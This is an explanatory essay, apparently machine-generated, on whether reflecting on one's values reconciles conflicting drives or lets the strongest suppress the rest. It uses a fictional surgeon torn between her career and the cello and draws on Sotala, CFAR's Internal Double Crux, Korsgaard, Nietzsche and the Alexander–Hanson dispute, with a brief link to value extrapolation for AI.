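# Does reflecting on one's values reconcile conflicting drives or let the strongest suppress the rest?

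## Drives, reflection and four ways a conflict can end

People often have conflicting desires. Some think hard about what they want and why, then say the conflict is settled. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers explain this differently. The person's motives may have been reconciled, or the strongest may have suppressed the rest, and the two outcomes can feel the same to that person.

An imaginary surgeon operates four days a week and may soon run her department. She has also played the cello since she was seven, and her quartet rehearses on two evenings that the new post would take up. Her career matters more to her, and she readily admits it, but she also cares deeply about the cello. She spends a month thinking the question over, on walks and with friends, and then says that she is giving up the cello and is at peace with that. Holding, Moore and colleagues (2022), who study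 how people drop goals, note that such decisions often take weeks or months, because people build their lives around their goals and begin to identify with them.

### The terms

A *drive* is a standing motive that pushes a person towards its own object, whether or not she endorses it. The surgeon has a drive towards her career and another towards playing. Drives differ from goals, which a person adopts and can finish with. For example, passing an examination is a goal, while the ambition that made her sit it is a drive. Much of the evidence concerns goals, but the two are not far apart. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, takes up the psychologist Kurt Lewin's view that committing oneself to a goal creates a tension that needs release, much as a biological drive does. Findings about goals can therefore bear on drives, with some caution, since a wish held for thirty years is unlikely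 to fade as readily as a task an experimenter assigned that morning.

A *subagent* is a part of a mind modelled as if it had its own beliefs and goals, without any claim about anatomy. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala (2019) models the whole mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and no straightforward hierarchy. The philosopher Sebo (2014) makes a weaker assumption in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*. He argues that if a person has at least some different beliefs and desires in different situations, she can rationally do what seems best for "part of me" while acting against what seems best for "me". A surgeon who books a weekend of chamber music while she is on call might be doing this.

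*Reflection* is the deliberate examination of one's own motives in order to decide which to act on, keep or change. Deciding which to act on is the easy part, but whether anyone can change a motive by deciding to is disputed. *You have to let go sometimes* (Kappes and Schattke, 2022), a review of research on giving up goals, describes two positions. Brandtstädter and Rothermund hold that nobody can let go of a blocked goal by deciding to, while Heckhausen and colleagues hold that people can dissolve a commitment intentionally. Kappes and Schattke conclude that a decision to let go is neither necessary nor sufficient for letting go.

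*Integration*, finally, is the process by which conflicting drives come to guide action without blocking each other.

### Four outcomes

The surgeon's statement fits at least four states of affairs.

It could be *suppression*, in which the losing drive still exists but something keeps it from guiding thought or action. The word also covers the deliberate effort to keep a drive down. Her wish to play is as strong as it was, but the cello is in the loft, she no longer has lunch with the violist, and she switches off the radio when a cello suite comes on. If she unknowingly keeps the wish out of her awareness, psychologists call this *repression*, and then her statement is sincere.

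In a *compromise*, each drive persists and is partly satisfied. Here, the surgeon's "giving up the cello" means only that she leaves the quartet. She still plays for an hour on Sundays, which is less than she would like, but she would not play at all if she considered only her career.

In *dissolution*, both drives remain, but the conflict ends because the belief that set them against each other has changed. Suppose she had always believed that playing was worthless below concert standard, and that the standard took three hours of practice a day. During her month she comes to see this as her old teacher's opinion, and a poor one. She gives up the three hours, and playing carols badly with her son now fully satisfies her wish to play and takes nothing from the department. Unlike compromise, dissolution leaves neither drive short of anything.

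*Deletion* means that the losing drive ceases to exist. The cello no longer interests her, even when she is at a recital.

Compromise and dissolution are both results of integration. Suppression and deletion are not, because in suppression one drive keeps blocking the other, and deletion leaves only one drive to guide anything. An outcome can also change over time. Kappes and Schattke describe experiments in which people came to value a goal less after researchers stopped them from pursuing it, though they had not decided to give it up. What is suppression this spring could be deletion in five years, so any verdict on the surgeon applies only to a particular time.

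### Why her report of peace does not settle it

*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025) pooled studies of how people adjust their goals and found that letting go of a goal was associated with less stress (a correlation of −0.25), anxiety (−0.21) and depression (−0.14). The surgeon's calm is therefore what one might expect if the wish had really gone.

One might also expect this if the wish were merely hard to bring to mind. Freund and Tomasik (2021), in *Managing conflicting goals through prioritization*, describe *goal shielding*, in which activating one goal makes a competing goal harder to think of. A surgeon who works sixty hours a week may go days without thinking of the cello, and on any of those days she could truthfully say that she feels no conflict. An experiment in Kappes and Schattke's review resembles her situation. Participants worked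 on two goals that competed for their time and then had to withdraw from one of them, either permanently or with the prospect of returning to it. Both groups felt less conflict afterward.

The surgeon's calm is slight evidence against suppression. The same review reports a study by Hubley and Scholer on "frozen" goals, which people have stopped working on but still care about. People with a larger share of these goals tended to report more stress, depression and anxiety. However, correlations of this kind are far too weak to decide a single case.

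People may also feel at peace because they approve of their reasons, whatever the state of the drive. In two studies by Holding and colleagues, summarised by Kappes and Schattke, people who dropped a goal because it no longer reflected their values reported more progress in letting go than people who dropped it out of shame or under pressure. A surgeon may feel settled simply because she thinks her reasons are good, whatever has happened to the wish.

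People's reports of their motives are only weakly related to what indirect measures pick up. In *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, Köllner and Schultheiss (2014) compared questionnaire answers with indirect measures, such as the stories people write about pictures. Across 56 samples and 6,151 people, the correlation was 0.13, so one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. A questionnaire answer is therefore poor evidence of whatever the indirect measures pick up. This does not prove that people are wrong about themselves, since the two kinds of measure may pick up different things. The study also dealt with achievement, affiliation and power rather than music.

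We can learn no more from the fact that she has stopped playing. Ritchie and colleagues (2021), in *Goals and Self-Efficacy Beliefs During the Initial COVID-19 Lockdown*, asked 161 people about a goal that the pandemic had put in question. Forty-three had stopped pursuing it or were undecided, and 28 of those still cared about it, by subtraction from the published figures. A lockdown differs from a month of reflection, but the result shows that people can often stop acting on a wish without losing it.

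### Observations that could tell the outcomes apart

We would learn more from four observations than from her report: whether keeping to the settlement takes effort, whether the old wish returns under stress, whether the weaker drive is still satisfied at all, and whether a change of circumstances revives it. The table shows what to expect from each outcome.

| Outcome | Effort | Stress | What the wish to play gets | Changed circumstances |
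|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Usually some, less if she avoids reminders | The wish tends to return | Nothing | It revives when the obstacle goes |
| Compromise | Some, to keep to the terms | She is tempted to break the terms | A part | Its share can grow or shrink |
| Dissolution | None | Conflict returns only if the old belief does | All it now seeks | Conflict returns only if the old belief does |
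| Deletion | None | Nothing returns | Nothing, and nothing is missing | She would have to acquire the wish afresh |

None of these tests is conclusive. Effort is the one people use first, and its absence is easy to misread. In *Beyond Resistance*, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed some 32,000 reports from 559 people in daily life. Those high in self-control had fewer conflicts between desires and goals to begin with, and they indulged their desires selectively. They did not appear to be exceptional at resisting desire. If the surgeon is like them, she may have arranged her days so that she never passes the concert hall, and then even a strong wish would take little effort to keep down. Or she may be indulging the wish on Sundays, which is a compromise.

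The case for watching the surgeon under stress comes partly from research on conditioning. When a person learns that a feared signal is now harmless, the old association usually survives, according to *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders* (2026), and it can return with time or after a new setback such as another rejection. This is an analogy, since a love of the cello is much more than a learned association. But stress could also mislead an observer. Sotala quotes a review by the neuroscientist Redgrave and colleagues on how stress shifts control of behaviour towards habit. The surgeon's most practised habits may well be surgical, so under strain she might work more, and an observer would wrongly conclude that her love of the cello had gone for good.

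Checking how far the weaker drive is satisfied is simpler, because a diary and a neighbour who can hear through the walls would provide enough evidence. This test separates compromise and dissolution from suppression and deletion. It cannot separate suppression from deletion, because in both cases the diary would have no record of the weaker drive being satisfied.

The last of the four, changed circumstances, is probably the most telling. In the experiment with the two competing goals, participants who had set one aside temporarily later got the chance to go back to it, and only some did. Those who went back had come to value the shelved goal only slightly less in the meantime, and their two goals had been closer in value from the start. For the others, the goal had lost about as much value as it had for the people who had lost it for good. Before the chance came, all of them had behaved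 alike. For the surgeon, the equivalent might be a hand tremor that forces her to stop operating at fifty-five but still lets her hold a bow. If she goes up to the loft that week, the wish was probably there all along. The drawback is that this evidence may take years to appear, fourteen in her case.

### Can drives negotiate?

To "come to terms", drives would have to understand an offer, compare it with what would happen if they refused, and keep to the agreement afterwards. It is not clear that a wish to play the cello can do any of this. Some things called subagents plainly cannot, such as one of Sotala's examples, a neural pattern that responds to boredom with an intention to look at the phone. One tradition in psychotherapy assumes that subagents can do more. In the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander's summary of it, which Scene Wiki's *Kaj Sotala* reproduces, a subagent that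 wants to be a musician can sabotage a student's work for a test, and enough therapy can help reconcile it with the subagent that wants to do well in school.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research whom Sotala quotes at length, also saw the parts of the mind as quite active. He once kept himself awake over a dull problem by imagining that a rival was about to solve it, and he described this as his "agency for Work" exploiting Anger to stop Sleep. He thought people bribe themselves with rewards much as they bribe others, and often break the bargain, but his examples involve more trickery than agreement.

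The four outcomes do not depend on who is right here, because they are defined only by what happens to each drive, not by how it happens. The Sunday hour could be an agreement between two parties in the surgeon's head or a schedule that one person drew up. The doubt does matter to whether a weak drive could ever hold out for better terms.

### What reflection does and what it should do

Observations like the ones above could in principle answer the descriptive question of what reflection does to conflicting drives, but what it should do to them is a normative question. Even if reflection nearly always ended in suppression, that alone would not show that anything had gone wrong. The surgeon may also have an urge to humiliate junior colleagues, which she experiences as alien and would gladly be rid of, and few people would want her reflection to leave that urge a fair share. Her wish to play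 the cello is different because she accepts it as her own. So the normative answer may depend on whether she endorses a desire, which is separate from how strong the desire is. The descriptive answer still limits the normative one, since there is little point in urging people to reconcile their drives by reflection if reflection cannot do it.

Both questions bear on *value extrapolation*, which means working out what a person would value if she knew more, thought longer and were more the person she wished to be. Its proponents want the result to guide whoever or whatever acts on her behalf, rather than her requests of the moment. The method extends the surgeon's month of reflection much further than she could. If reflection tends to suppress the weaker drive, the extrapolated surgeon may want only her career, and a helper who followed her wishes would sell the cello. Playing is a *minority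 value* of hers, meaning that it carries little weight in her decisions compared with her other values, and everyone has such values. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes extending the method to all of humanity as a target for very capable AI, so a bias in how one mind settles its conflicts could recur in every mind that is extrapolated. Asking the extrapolated surgeon whether she is content would not expose the bias, because she might report the same peace whether her wish to play had been satisfied or suppressed.

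## The view that reflection reconciles drives

On one view, the surgeon's month of reflection really did reconcile her drives. They had conflicted because each rested on a partial understanding of her situation. Reflection combined these into a fuller understanding, and the conflict ended without any drive being suppressed. Proponents of this view include writers on practical rationality, psychotherapists and moral philosophers. They share no theory of the mind, but they agree that inner conflict is mostly a breakdown of communication, so suppressing one side leaves the cause in place.

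### Akrasia as disagreement

*Akrasia* is the philosophical term for acting against one's own judgement. The surgeon resolves on Sunday to write her application for the headship on Monday evening, but then plays scales instead. She would say that she knew better, but on Sotala's account in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, only part of her did. Some of her subagents expect good things from the application and others doubt it, so her mind as a whole has never concluded that writing it is the better plan.

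Sotala starts by observing that people readily correct themselves in ordinary life. Someone who learns that he could save time by doing his chores in another order will probably change the order. Sotala thinks this sometimes fails because people are uncertain. They know from experience that unhealthy food tastes good, but they have only read about the harm it does. Distant rewards may never arrive. Looking at one's phone is usually worse than letting one's mind wander, but it occasionally turns up something much better. When the evidence is this mixed, he argues, the brain falls back on whatever has worked best before, which is reasonable, since most new responses are likely to be wrong. The surgeon, for example, has thirty-four years of evidence that playing feels good but no evidence about running a department.

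If akrasia is disagreement between subagents, they can end it by sharing their beliefs. Sotala gives several reasons why this often fails to happen. One is that people need some slack to test whether a new behaviour is better, and a surgeon who works sixty hours a week may have none. More often, in his account, the obstacle is a *protector*, a subagent that exists to prevent a repeat of something catastrophic and can overrule the subagent that does the ordinary planning. The term comes from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy with a similar outlook.

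Sotala's example is a man called Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. One protector therefore makes him say yes to everything, and as an adult he promises far too much. Saying no still feels dangerous, so he develops a second protector, which keeps him away from anyone who might ask him for something. People ask him anyway, so a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed, which at least gives him an acceptable excuse. Telling Eric that he is free to refuse would help little, because the part of him that plans already knows this. The first protector holds the mistaken belief, and the planning part has no direct access to it. Sotala thinks Eric can still reach the belief by recalling the original memories and seeing that he no longer lives in his childhood home. *Resolving internal conflicts requires listening to what*, an essay on the same therapy, compares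 this with the treatment of phobias, in which people find out that what they fear is much less dangerous than they had learned to believe.

Eric's protector is wrong about the danger, but a subagent could also be right to resist. Sotala describes someone who stands by a friend only because of one belief. A subagent that values the friend then has reason to leave that belief unexamined, because the other subagents would drop the friend if it turned out to be false. Similarly, suppose the surgeon's ambition has tolerated the cello all these years because she believes playing keeps her fingers nimble for surgery. If she finds that it makes no difference, she will know more, but her wish to play will have lost its best protection.

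### Internal Double Crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed an exercise on the principle that sharing beliefs ends conflicts. It adapts a method in which two people who disagree look for a *double crux*, a belief that would lead either of them to change sides if they changed their mind about it. *Internal Double Crux*, a chapter of the CFAR handbook, applies this method to one person's contradictory beliefs or desires. It assumes that at least one of the models of the world behind them is "wrong, miscalibrated, or incomplete", and that usually both are. The chapter acknowledges that no formal research supports the exercise.

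The surgeon would begin by drawing two dots at the top of a sheet of paper, one for each side, and labelling them "Career" and "Hobby". Following the handbook, she would then check that each side would accept its name, and change "Hobby" to "Music" because someone who loves the cello wouldn't call it a hobby. In the handbook's own example, someone torn between running and watching television has taken sides before starting by labelling the second option "laze around".

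The side that feels more urgent goes first, or she can toss a coin. She tosses one, and Music goes first. She now has to put herself in the frame of mind of wanting to play, which is harder than describing that wish from outside, and write down one thing missing from Career's side. She writes that the quartet is the only place all week where nobody needs her to decide anything. Then she switches to Career. Before objecting, she has to find some truth in what she wrote for Music, and she admits that she is kinder to her junior colleagues on the mornings after a rehearsal. After that, she adds one point for Career by writing that the post comes up about once in fifteen years. She switches back to Music, acknowledges this and adds another point, and she keeps alternating until the disagreement, in the handbook's words, "dissolves (or transforms)".

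She also moderates throughout. If one side makes three points at once, she holds it to one. If a side can produce only a scribble or a row of capital As, she leaves that on the page and then asks for the acknowledgement. She should give extra help to whichever side she likes less.

According to the handbook, the conflict very often turns out to be about something else, and the surgeon should then write two new names on a new sheet. At this point she might come across her old teacher's opinion about concert standard. Once she has written it down, she can ask whether she believes it, and if she doesn't, the conflict may disappear.

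CFAR also teaches the exercise as four short instructions: find an internal disagreement, operationalise it, seek double cruxes, and resonate. Operationalising would mean replacing "music or career" with something definite, such as the quartet's two evenings from September onwards. A double crux might be whether the head of department has to attend the evening meetings. If she does not, Career has no objection to the quartet, and if she does, Music has to admit that the quartet cannot go on as it is. The page that lists these instructions, also called *Internal Double Crux*, describes the aim as letting two inner voices "debate and compromise". The handbook's aim is higher, that both sides move towards the truth and no longer conflict. This report calls that outcome a dissolution, and a person who hopes for it may well end up with a compromise.

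The limited evidence for the exercise comes from people who have used it. A wiki page, also titled *Internal Double Crux*, retells an experience of Anna Salamon, who developed the technique. She was about to take part in a physics demonstration in which a person lets go of a bowling ball on a rope and stands still while it swings back. Part of her thought this was obviously safe, but another part was afraid. When she attended to the fear, she pictured herself leaning forward after letting go, a real danger that the physics had left out. She stood up straight against something solid, which dealt with the fear. The AI researcher Alex Turner reports in *Internalizing Internal Double Crux* that he solved several long-standing problems in two weeks, often in under five minutes each and, as far as he could tell, for good, though two weeks is too short to know whether the solutions would last. His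 examples include a belief that he was worth less than other people, a belief that attendance at his events measured his worth, and a phobia of bees and flies. None of these involves two things he wanted but could not both have.

### A community of voices

The psychologist William Stiles developed a similar account, the *assimilation model*, mainly from detailed case studies of psychotherapy. In this model, experiences leave traces, which Stiles calls voices because they can speak and act when something reactivates them. Most of a person's voices fit together in a community that she can draw on when she needs to. A voice stays outside the community if it comes from an experience that was too painful or too much at odds with how she sees herself.

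An outsider voice might be a thought the surgeon could not bring herself to say aloud, for instance that she never chose medicine and went into it to please her father. Her love of the cello does not qualify, since she talks about it freely. Stiles and his colleagues distinguish eight stages, numbered 0 to 7, in the relation between an outsider voice and the person's other voices.

| Stage | Name | What it might look like in the surgeon |
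|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warded off | She is unaware of the thought |
| 1 | Unwanted thoughts | A friend leaves medicine, the thought comes up, and she changes the subject |
| 2 | Vague awareness | She is miserable and cannot say why |
| 3 | Problem statement | She can say that part of her never chose this job |
| 4 | Understanding | The resentful voice and the dutiful one begin to make sense to each other |
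| 5 | Application | She tries refusing an extra shift |
| 6 | Problem solution | She has fewer shifts, and stops resenting the ones she works |
| 7 | Mastery | She handles such requests without thinking of them as a problem |

Reaching stage 4 requires what Stiles calls a *meaning bridge*, a word, image, story or gesture that means the same thing to both voices. Until then, the dutiful voice talks about patients and the resentful one about escape, and neither makes sense to the other. One day the surgeon remarks that she has been on call for everybody since she was a girl. The phrase describes both the work her dutiful side is proud of and what her other side is tired of.

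Stiles has an advantage over CFAR here because neither voice has to be wrong for this to work. The surgeon does have duties and did not choose them. The bridge gives the two sides a common language, which they would need for any bargain.

Stiles describes distress as slight at stage 0, where avoidance is working. It peaks around stage 2, then eases until the matter stirs little feeling at stage 7. The surgeon who reports peace could therefore be at stage 7, or at stage 0 and have repressed the thought.

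### Korsgaard's two models

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard asks what makes an action the person's own. In *Self-Constitution* (2009) she contrasts two pictures of the soul. In the *combat model*, reason and desire are rival forces, and the person does whatever the winner wants. Korsgaard objects that this leaves out the person. If ambition defeats the love of music, we know which force was stronger, but we have no reason to say the surgeon decided anything. If she sides with reason and counts its victories as hers, there must be more to her than the two forces, because someone has to take that side, and the combat model does not explain what that is.

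Korsgaard takes her alternative, the *constitutional model*, from Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates compares the soul to a city. Each part of the soul has a job. Appetite makes proposals, reason decides whether to act on them, and spirit, the part that feels pride and anger, carries out the decision. The surgeon's wish to play is a proposal to keep her Thursdays free. She considers it and refuses, and her resolve stops her from ringing the violist. Her wish has done its job even though it lost, and the decision belongs to the whole of her, just as citizens who spoke against a war still belong to the city that went to war.

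This account describes what it takes to act well as one person, and Korsgaard does not suppose that everyone manages it. Plato describes a man who restrains his worse appetites by force and fear rather than persuasion, and whose better desires usually win. Others find him respectable, but Plato says he is really two men. The surgeon who hides her cello in the loft would be much like him.

A fair hearing doesn't guarantee that the weaker drive will be acted on, though. The surgeon could decide against the Thursdays every week until she retires without her reason ever exceeding its proper role. Her wish to play would still have some influence on her thinking, which a fully suppressed drive would not, but she would play no more than if she had forced the wish down.

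### Two drives that want the same evenings

The handbook's central inference is that conflict comes from confusion, so reducing confusion will tend to reduce conflict. This holds in the bowling ball example, because both parts of Salamon wanted her face intact and disagreed only about whether it was in danger. Eric's case is similar, since no part of him gains anything from a danger that no longer exists.

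The handbook extends the inference to wanting to run and wanting to stay on the couch. It claims that one part of you has concluded that running will help achieve your goals, another has concluded that it won't, and these conclusions cannot both be true. But they contradict each other only if they are about the same goals. Running is good for your health and staying on the couch is good for rest, and you still have to choose between them when you have time for only one.

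Suppose then that the surgeon has all the facts. The department needs her on both evenings, the quartet cannot reschedule, and neither drive rests on a mistake, even about how much the other stands to lose. Her ambition still ranks two evenings at the department first, one evening each second and two evenings of music last, while her love of the cello ranks them in the opposite order. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly disagree about how probable something is. His theorem does not apply to what they want. Learning exactly how much I want the last ticket does not by itself give you a reason to want it less.

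Full information would still help her by showing where an evening is worth most. Suppose, using invented figures, that one evening gives each drive 80% of what two would. A second evening at the department then adds 20 points for her career, while a first evening with the quartet adds 80 for her music. If her career counts three times as much as her music, the comparison is 60 against 80, and she spends one evening with the quartet. If it counts five times as much, the comparison is 100 against 80, and she spends both at the department. The facts are the same in both cases, so the weights alone determine whether her music gets an evening. Sotala's own account of how the brain selects an action allows for such weights. He draws on a model in which many brain systems send bids to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, where some bids count for more than others and the winner inhibits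 the rest.

Proponents' best reply is that drives are seldom aimed at time itself. The handbook cites a saying from couples' therapy, that the quarrel is never really about the dishes. The surgeon's wish to play might be at bottom a wish for company that needs nothing from her, and her ambition might be a wish for her colleagues' respect. Both can be satisfied in many ways, few of which would take up her Thursdays. Finding the underlying wish probably settles many conflicts that look like contests over time, although CFAR can cite only its experience with workshop participants and has no count of how many. It will not settle all of them. The surgeon may have no deeper wish than to play late Beethoven with these three people before the violist gets too old.

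The reply also carries a risk, since a person can redescribe her weaker drive until it fits into whatever time is left over. If she can articulate her ambition but not a competing wish, she might decide that the wish is really just for company, because that would leave her ambition undisturbed. Salamon came to believe that her exercise often had this effect. In *Comment reply*, an essay on why CFAR achieved less than she had hoped, she describes a man she calls Bob, who had burnt out badly from working on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about this, and he went back to work. About a year later he burnt out again. She has several similar stories, and guesses that the more verbal parts of people's minds often confused or overpowered the less verbal parts, even when the verbal parts were mistaken. She admits she featured the exercise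 prominently in workshops largely because it seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously.

Some people burn out twice without doing the exercise, so Bob's case alone is weak evidence. The handbook chapter's author replied that Salamon had since developed a different version, and that nobody had reported this problem after about a dozen sessions of the older one, each with about 30 people. But Bob wouldn't have reported a problem when he left the room either. He could have reported it only a year later, and only if he had connected his burnout with the exercise. CFAR has since dropped the exercise from its workshops.

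Korsgaard and Stiles could also answer without finding the surgeon more evenings. They could grant that her wish to play has lost and still distinguish between ways of losing. *Why Control Creates Conflict, and When to Open Instead* (2026) argues that when one agent tries to control another, it stops hearing from it, and the two are drawn into a steadily worsening tug-of-war. The paper offers this for readers to check against their own experience and does not claim to prove it. If this is right, a surgeon who has heard the wish out and refused it will probably notice when the department appoints a deputy in the spring and her Thursdays become free, while one who has spent the winter switching off the radio may not.

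## The view that reflection is rule by the strongest drive

When the surgeon moderates between Career and Music on her sheet of paper, she must not favour either. On a rival view, no part of her can be neutral, because whatever moderates is itself one of her drives, and reflection is how that drive prevails over the others.

This view combines two claims. Nietzsche claims in *Daybreak* (1881) that one drive does overpower the others in reflection. The essayist Scott Alexander has defended the claim that this ought to happen, at least where conscious goals conflict with unconscious urges. A person could accept either claim without the other. She might think that ambition always wins and regret it, or think that reflection could be fair to every drive but prefer that one prevail.

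### Six ways to weaken a drive

In section 109 of the book, Nietzsche says he can find only six ways of fighting a violent drive. The surgeon could try any of them on her wish to play.

She could avoid every opportunity to play, for longer and longer periods, until the wish fades. She hopes the loft will do this. She could play on a strict timetable, on Sundays from four to five, which would leave her untroubled for the rest of the week and might prepare her to stop altogether. She could play day and night until the cello disgusts her, though Nietzsche warns that people who try this usually end like the rider who gallops his horse to death and breaks his own neck. Or she could link playing so firmly to a painful thought that the idea of playing begins to hurt, as a man keeps himself from stealing by picturing the contempt of people he respects. Nietzsche includes wounded pride in this method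 and cites Byron, who wrote in his diary that he refused to be the slave of any appetite.

The fifth method is to divert her energy into new and exhausting work or into her other drives, which leaves less for the troublesome one. The last is to weaken her whole body, as the ascetic does to subdue his sensuality, often ruining his health and reason as well.

None of the methods on this list involves finding out what the drive is aimed at or whether it rests on a mistake, so the list doesn't include dissolution. The timetable is a compromise for as long as she keeps to it. Most of the other methods begin as suppression and end as deletion if the wish withers.

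Nietzsche then denies that the person herself fights the drive. He says she has no power over whether she wants to fight it, which method she picks or whether it works, because her intellect is "only the blind instrument of another drive", which might be a love of rest, a fear of disgrace, or love. On this view, when the surgeon complains that her music is getting out of hand, the complaint comes from her ambition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche* describes the resulting self as a shifting organisation of competing drives, in which a person's actions express one drive or another.

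He adds that people suffer from the force of a drive only when another drive, at least as forceful, opposes it. An uncomfortable consequence, which he does not draw, is that a strong drive can override a weak one without the person suffering from it. Suppose the surgeon's love of music is feeble beside her ambition. She will never experience her ambition as a problem, however many evenings it takes up, because she has no drive strong enough to oppose it. She will say she is at peace, but only because the two drives are so unequal.

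### Whether the motive for reflecting decides the result

Nietzsche offers examples but no evidence, though part of his claim hardly needs any, since nobody spends a month on a question without some motive. But the motive for starting an inquiry need not decide its outcome. The surgeon may sit down with her sheet of paper because she is ambitious and wants the matter closed, and then discover that the head of department can skip the evening meetings. Newspaper owners have paid for investigations that ended up embarrassing them. To show that reflection is a conquest by the strongest drive, Nietzsche would have to show that the intellect cannot discover anything that goes against the drive behind the inquiry.

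A defender of Nietzsche could say that when reflection goes against ambition, another drive, perhaps curiosity, has taken over the intellect. This may be true, but the defender could say the same about any result. The theory would then no longer predict which drive will prevail, and would only describe the outcome afterwards.

Nietzsche may not have held the extreme version. Later in the same book, in §560, he writes that people are free to tend their drives as a gardener tends plants, though few know it. Constâncio, in *Nietzsche's Daybreak §560*, asks whether consciousness can then have no effect on action, or whether it helps make us what we are even though it is not an agent. If people have any choice about which drives to cultivate, the intellect is more than a blind instrument.

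### Plato's oligarchic man

Plato described a mind much like the one in *Daybreak*, but he thought something was wrong with it. The respectable man who is really two men, whom Korsgaard would call badly governed, is the oligarchic man of Book VIII of the *Republic*. As a boy he saw his father ruined, and poverty frightened him into making money. Plato pictures the love of money on a throne in his soul, with reason and spirit as its slaves. He uses his reason only to work out how to turn a little money into more, and his spirit only to admire wealth and the wealthy. He has other desires, some of them dishonest, but he holds them down because he fears for his property.

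Plato suggests looking for those desires when the man becomes guardian to an orphan and can cheat the child without risk. The man fails this test by changed circumstances because only fear was restraining him, and here he has nothing to fear.

In Plato's oligarchic man, reason serves a drive, as it does in Nietzsche's account. But Plato thought reason could play other roles, and that it did in a well-ordered soul. The oligarchic man therefore shows that reflection can help one drive suppress the others, but not that this is all it ever does, unless one already believes that everyone is like him.

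### Sublimation

Ken Gemes, a philosopher who has compared Nietzsche with Freud, is among several scholars who find a gentler kind of rule in Nietzsche. In *sublimation*, as Gemes reads him, a strong drive redirects a weaker one toward the strong drive's ends, so the weaker drive is still expressed, but indirectly. He argues that this makes a person more unified, and that she becomes less unified when a drive is instead cut off from the rest of her mind and comes out in symptoms.

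Suppose the surgeon becomes head of department and starts a series of concerts in the hospital atrium to pay for a new scanner. She plays in them, with the old quartet when they are free. The scanner furthers her ambition, and the concerts satisfy her wish to play on four evenings a year.

Her ambition still controls the concerts. She chooses a programme that leans towards Vivaldi because the donors do, and if a golf day turns out to raise more money, the concerts will stop. Yet her wish to play is still partly satisfied, since she plays the cello with people she likes, which is what she wanted. By the definitions used so far, this is a compromise, even though her ambition alone determined its terms.

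It would be different if, out of ambition, she had merely applied the patience she learned from practising scales to practising sutures. She would then be using something she gained from music while her wish to play went unsatisfied. That would be suppression rather than sublimation, unless the wish itself had changed and she now wanted from surgery what she used to want from the cello.

Gemes's reading separates two meanings of "conquest", that one drive decides and that the other gets nothing. Even if Nietzsche is right that some drive always rules, a weaker drive may still be fairly well satisfied, but only as long as it is useful to the ruling drive.

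### The dispute between Alexander and Hanson

In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), Alexander came to the normative claim by considering a man who loses his wife and children through drinking and says he wishes he could stop. According to what Alexander calls the Naive Theory, the man means it, and something unconscious is taking control of his actions. According to the Cynic's Theory, he prefers whisky to his family, and his conscious mind hides this from him because people pity a drunk who repents.

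Alexander argued that both theories describe the same facts and differ only over which of the man's two preferences to call real. In both, the conscious mind determines what the man says and the unconscious mind determines what he does. Alexander sided with the conscious mind. He argued briefly that conscious minds are potentially rational, are informed by morality and have experiences, while unconscious minds lack all three traits.

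The economist Robin Hanson replied that this reasoning was circular, because calling conscious goals the person's and unconscious goals the genome's already implies that the person's should win. Hanson favoured a compromise between the conflicting parts. He had recently argued for it at a meetup, where everyone he spoke to preferred "vigilant internal war".

Hanson also had a low opinion of the conscious mind, the side Alexander had chosen. Hanson's *Resolving Your Hypocrisy* compares it to a company's public relations department, which tells a high-minded story about decisions that others make for less noble reasons. If that is right, letting the conscious mind rule means letting the part of a person that makes decisions look good define what that person values.

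In his defense, Alexander said that his unconscious would make him run from a haunted house even though he knows there are no ghosts, and that it cares more about one photogenic American than about one starving Ethiopian. He also had obsessive-compulsive disorder, which would make him uncomfortable for the rest of the day unless he closed a door eighty-two times, and he saw no reason to give "miswired circuits in the basal ganglia" the respect due to a person. Hanson answered that this evidence showed only that Alexander's conscious mind thought well of itself. Alexander replied that one could say the same about any belief, including his belief in evolution.

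Alexander is right that everyone has to judge by the reasons that seem good to them, and that reasons aren't bad just because a conscious mind produced them. But his examples are a poor basis for a general rule, because nearly all of them are fears, biases and compulsions. The surgeon's love of the cello is also unchosen, yet it is very different from a compulsion to close a door eighty-two times. Hanson's more modest position, that sometimes the conscious goals are better and sometimes the unconscious ones are, fits a wider range of cases.

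### The button test

In his 2011 essay sequence *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Alexander, writing as Yvain, gave a different reason for refusing to compromise. He argued that you should negotiate only with intelligent beings. It would be pointless to offer a tornado several empty villages to flatten in exchange for sparing the towns, because a tornado cannot keep its word and never wanted to destroy towns. Alexander thought the unconscious was much the same, because it will go on seeking reward and avoiding punishment whatever you think you have agreed with it.

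To show that an urge is not a real preference, he imagined a dieter with a cookie in front of him, and a boy called Timmy who wants to be an astronaut. He compared them in three situations.

If Timmy had a button that would make him an astronaut, he would press it. If the dieter had a button that would send a cookie from the shop straight into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it when no cookie was in sight. If each instead had a button that removed his desire, the dieter would press his without hesitation, but Timmy would avoid his, because he would never become an astronaut if he stopped wanting to be one. If both were distracted, the dieter would forget the cookie and not mind when he remembered it later, while Timmy would be furious to find that he had missed the deadline for astronaut school.

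On this account, a preference, unlike an urge, keeps steering a person towards the same result when circumstances change. The surgeon's wish to play music counts as a preference because she would gladly press a button for a year of free Thursdays, would shrink from one that made her indifferent to music, and is cross for days when she misses a rehearsal. Her urge to humiliate junior colleagues probably doesn't count, because she would probably be willing to press a button that removed it.

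Alexander's argument therefore gives her no reason to shut out the cello. It favours endorsed desires over unendorsed ones, whatever their strength. The dieter's urge may well be stronger than his wish to diet, but Alexander would still favour the diet.

### Desires that the test sorts badly

Alexander's readers found desires that behave partly like the cookie and partly like the space programme. Many heroin addicts would press the button that removed the craving. But an addict can also plan, lie and travel across a city to get heroin, so the craving leads to the same result in varied circumstances. One reader pointed out that an addict who can use his full intelligence to get the drug can hardly claim that the part of him that wants it is too stupid to bargain with.

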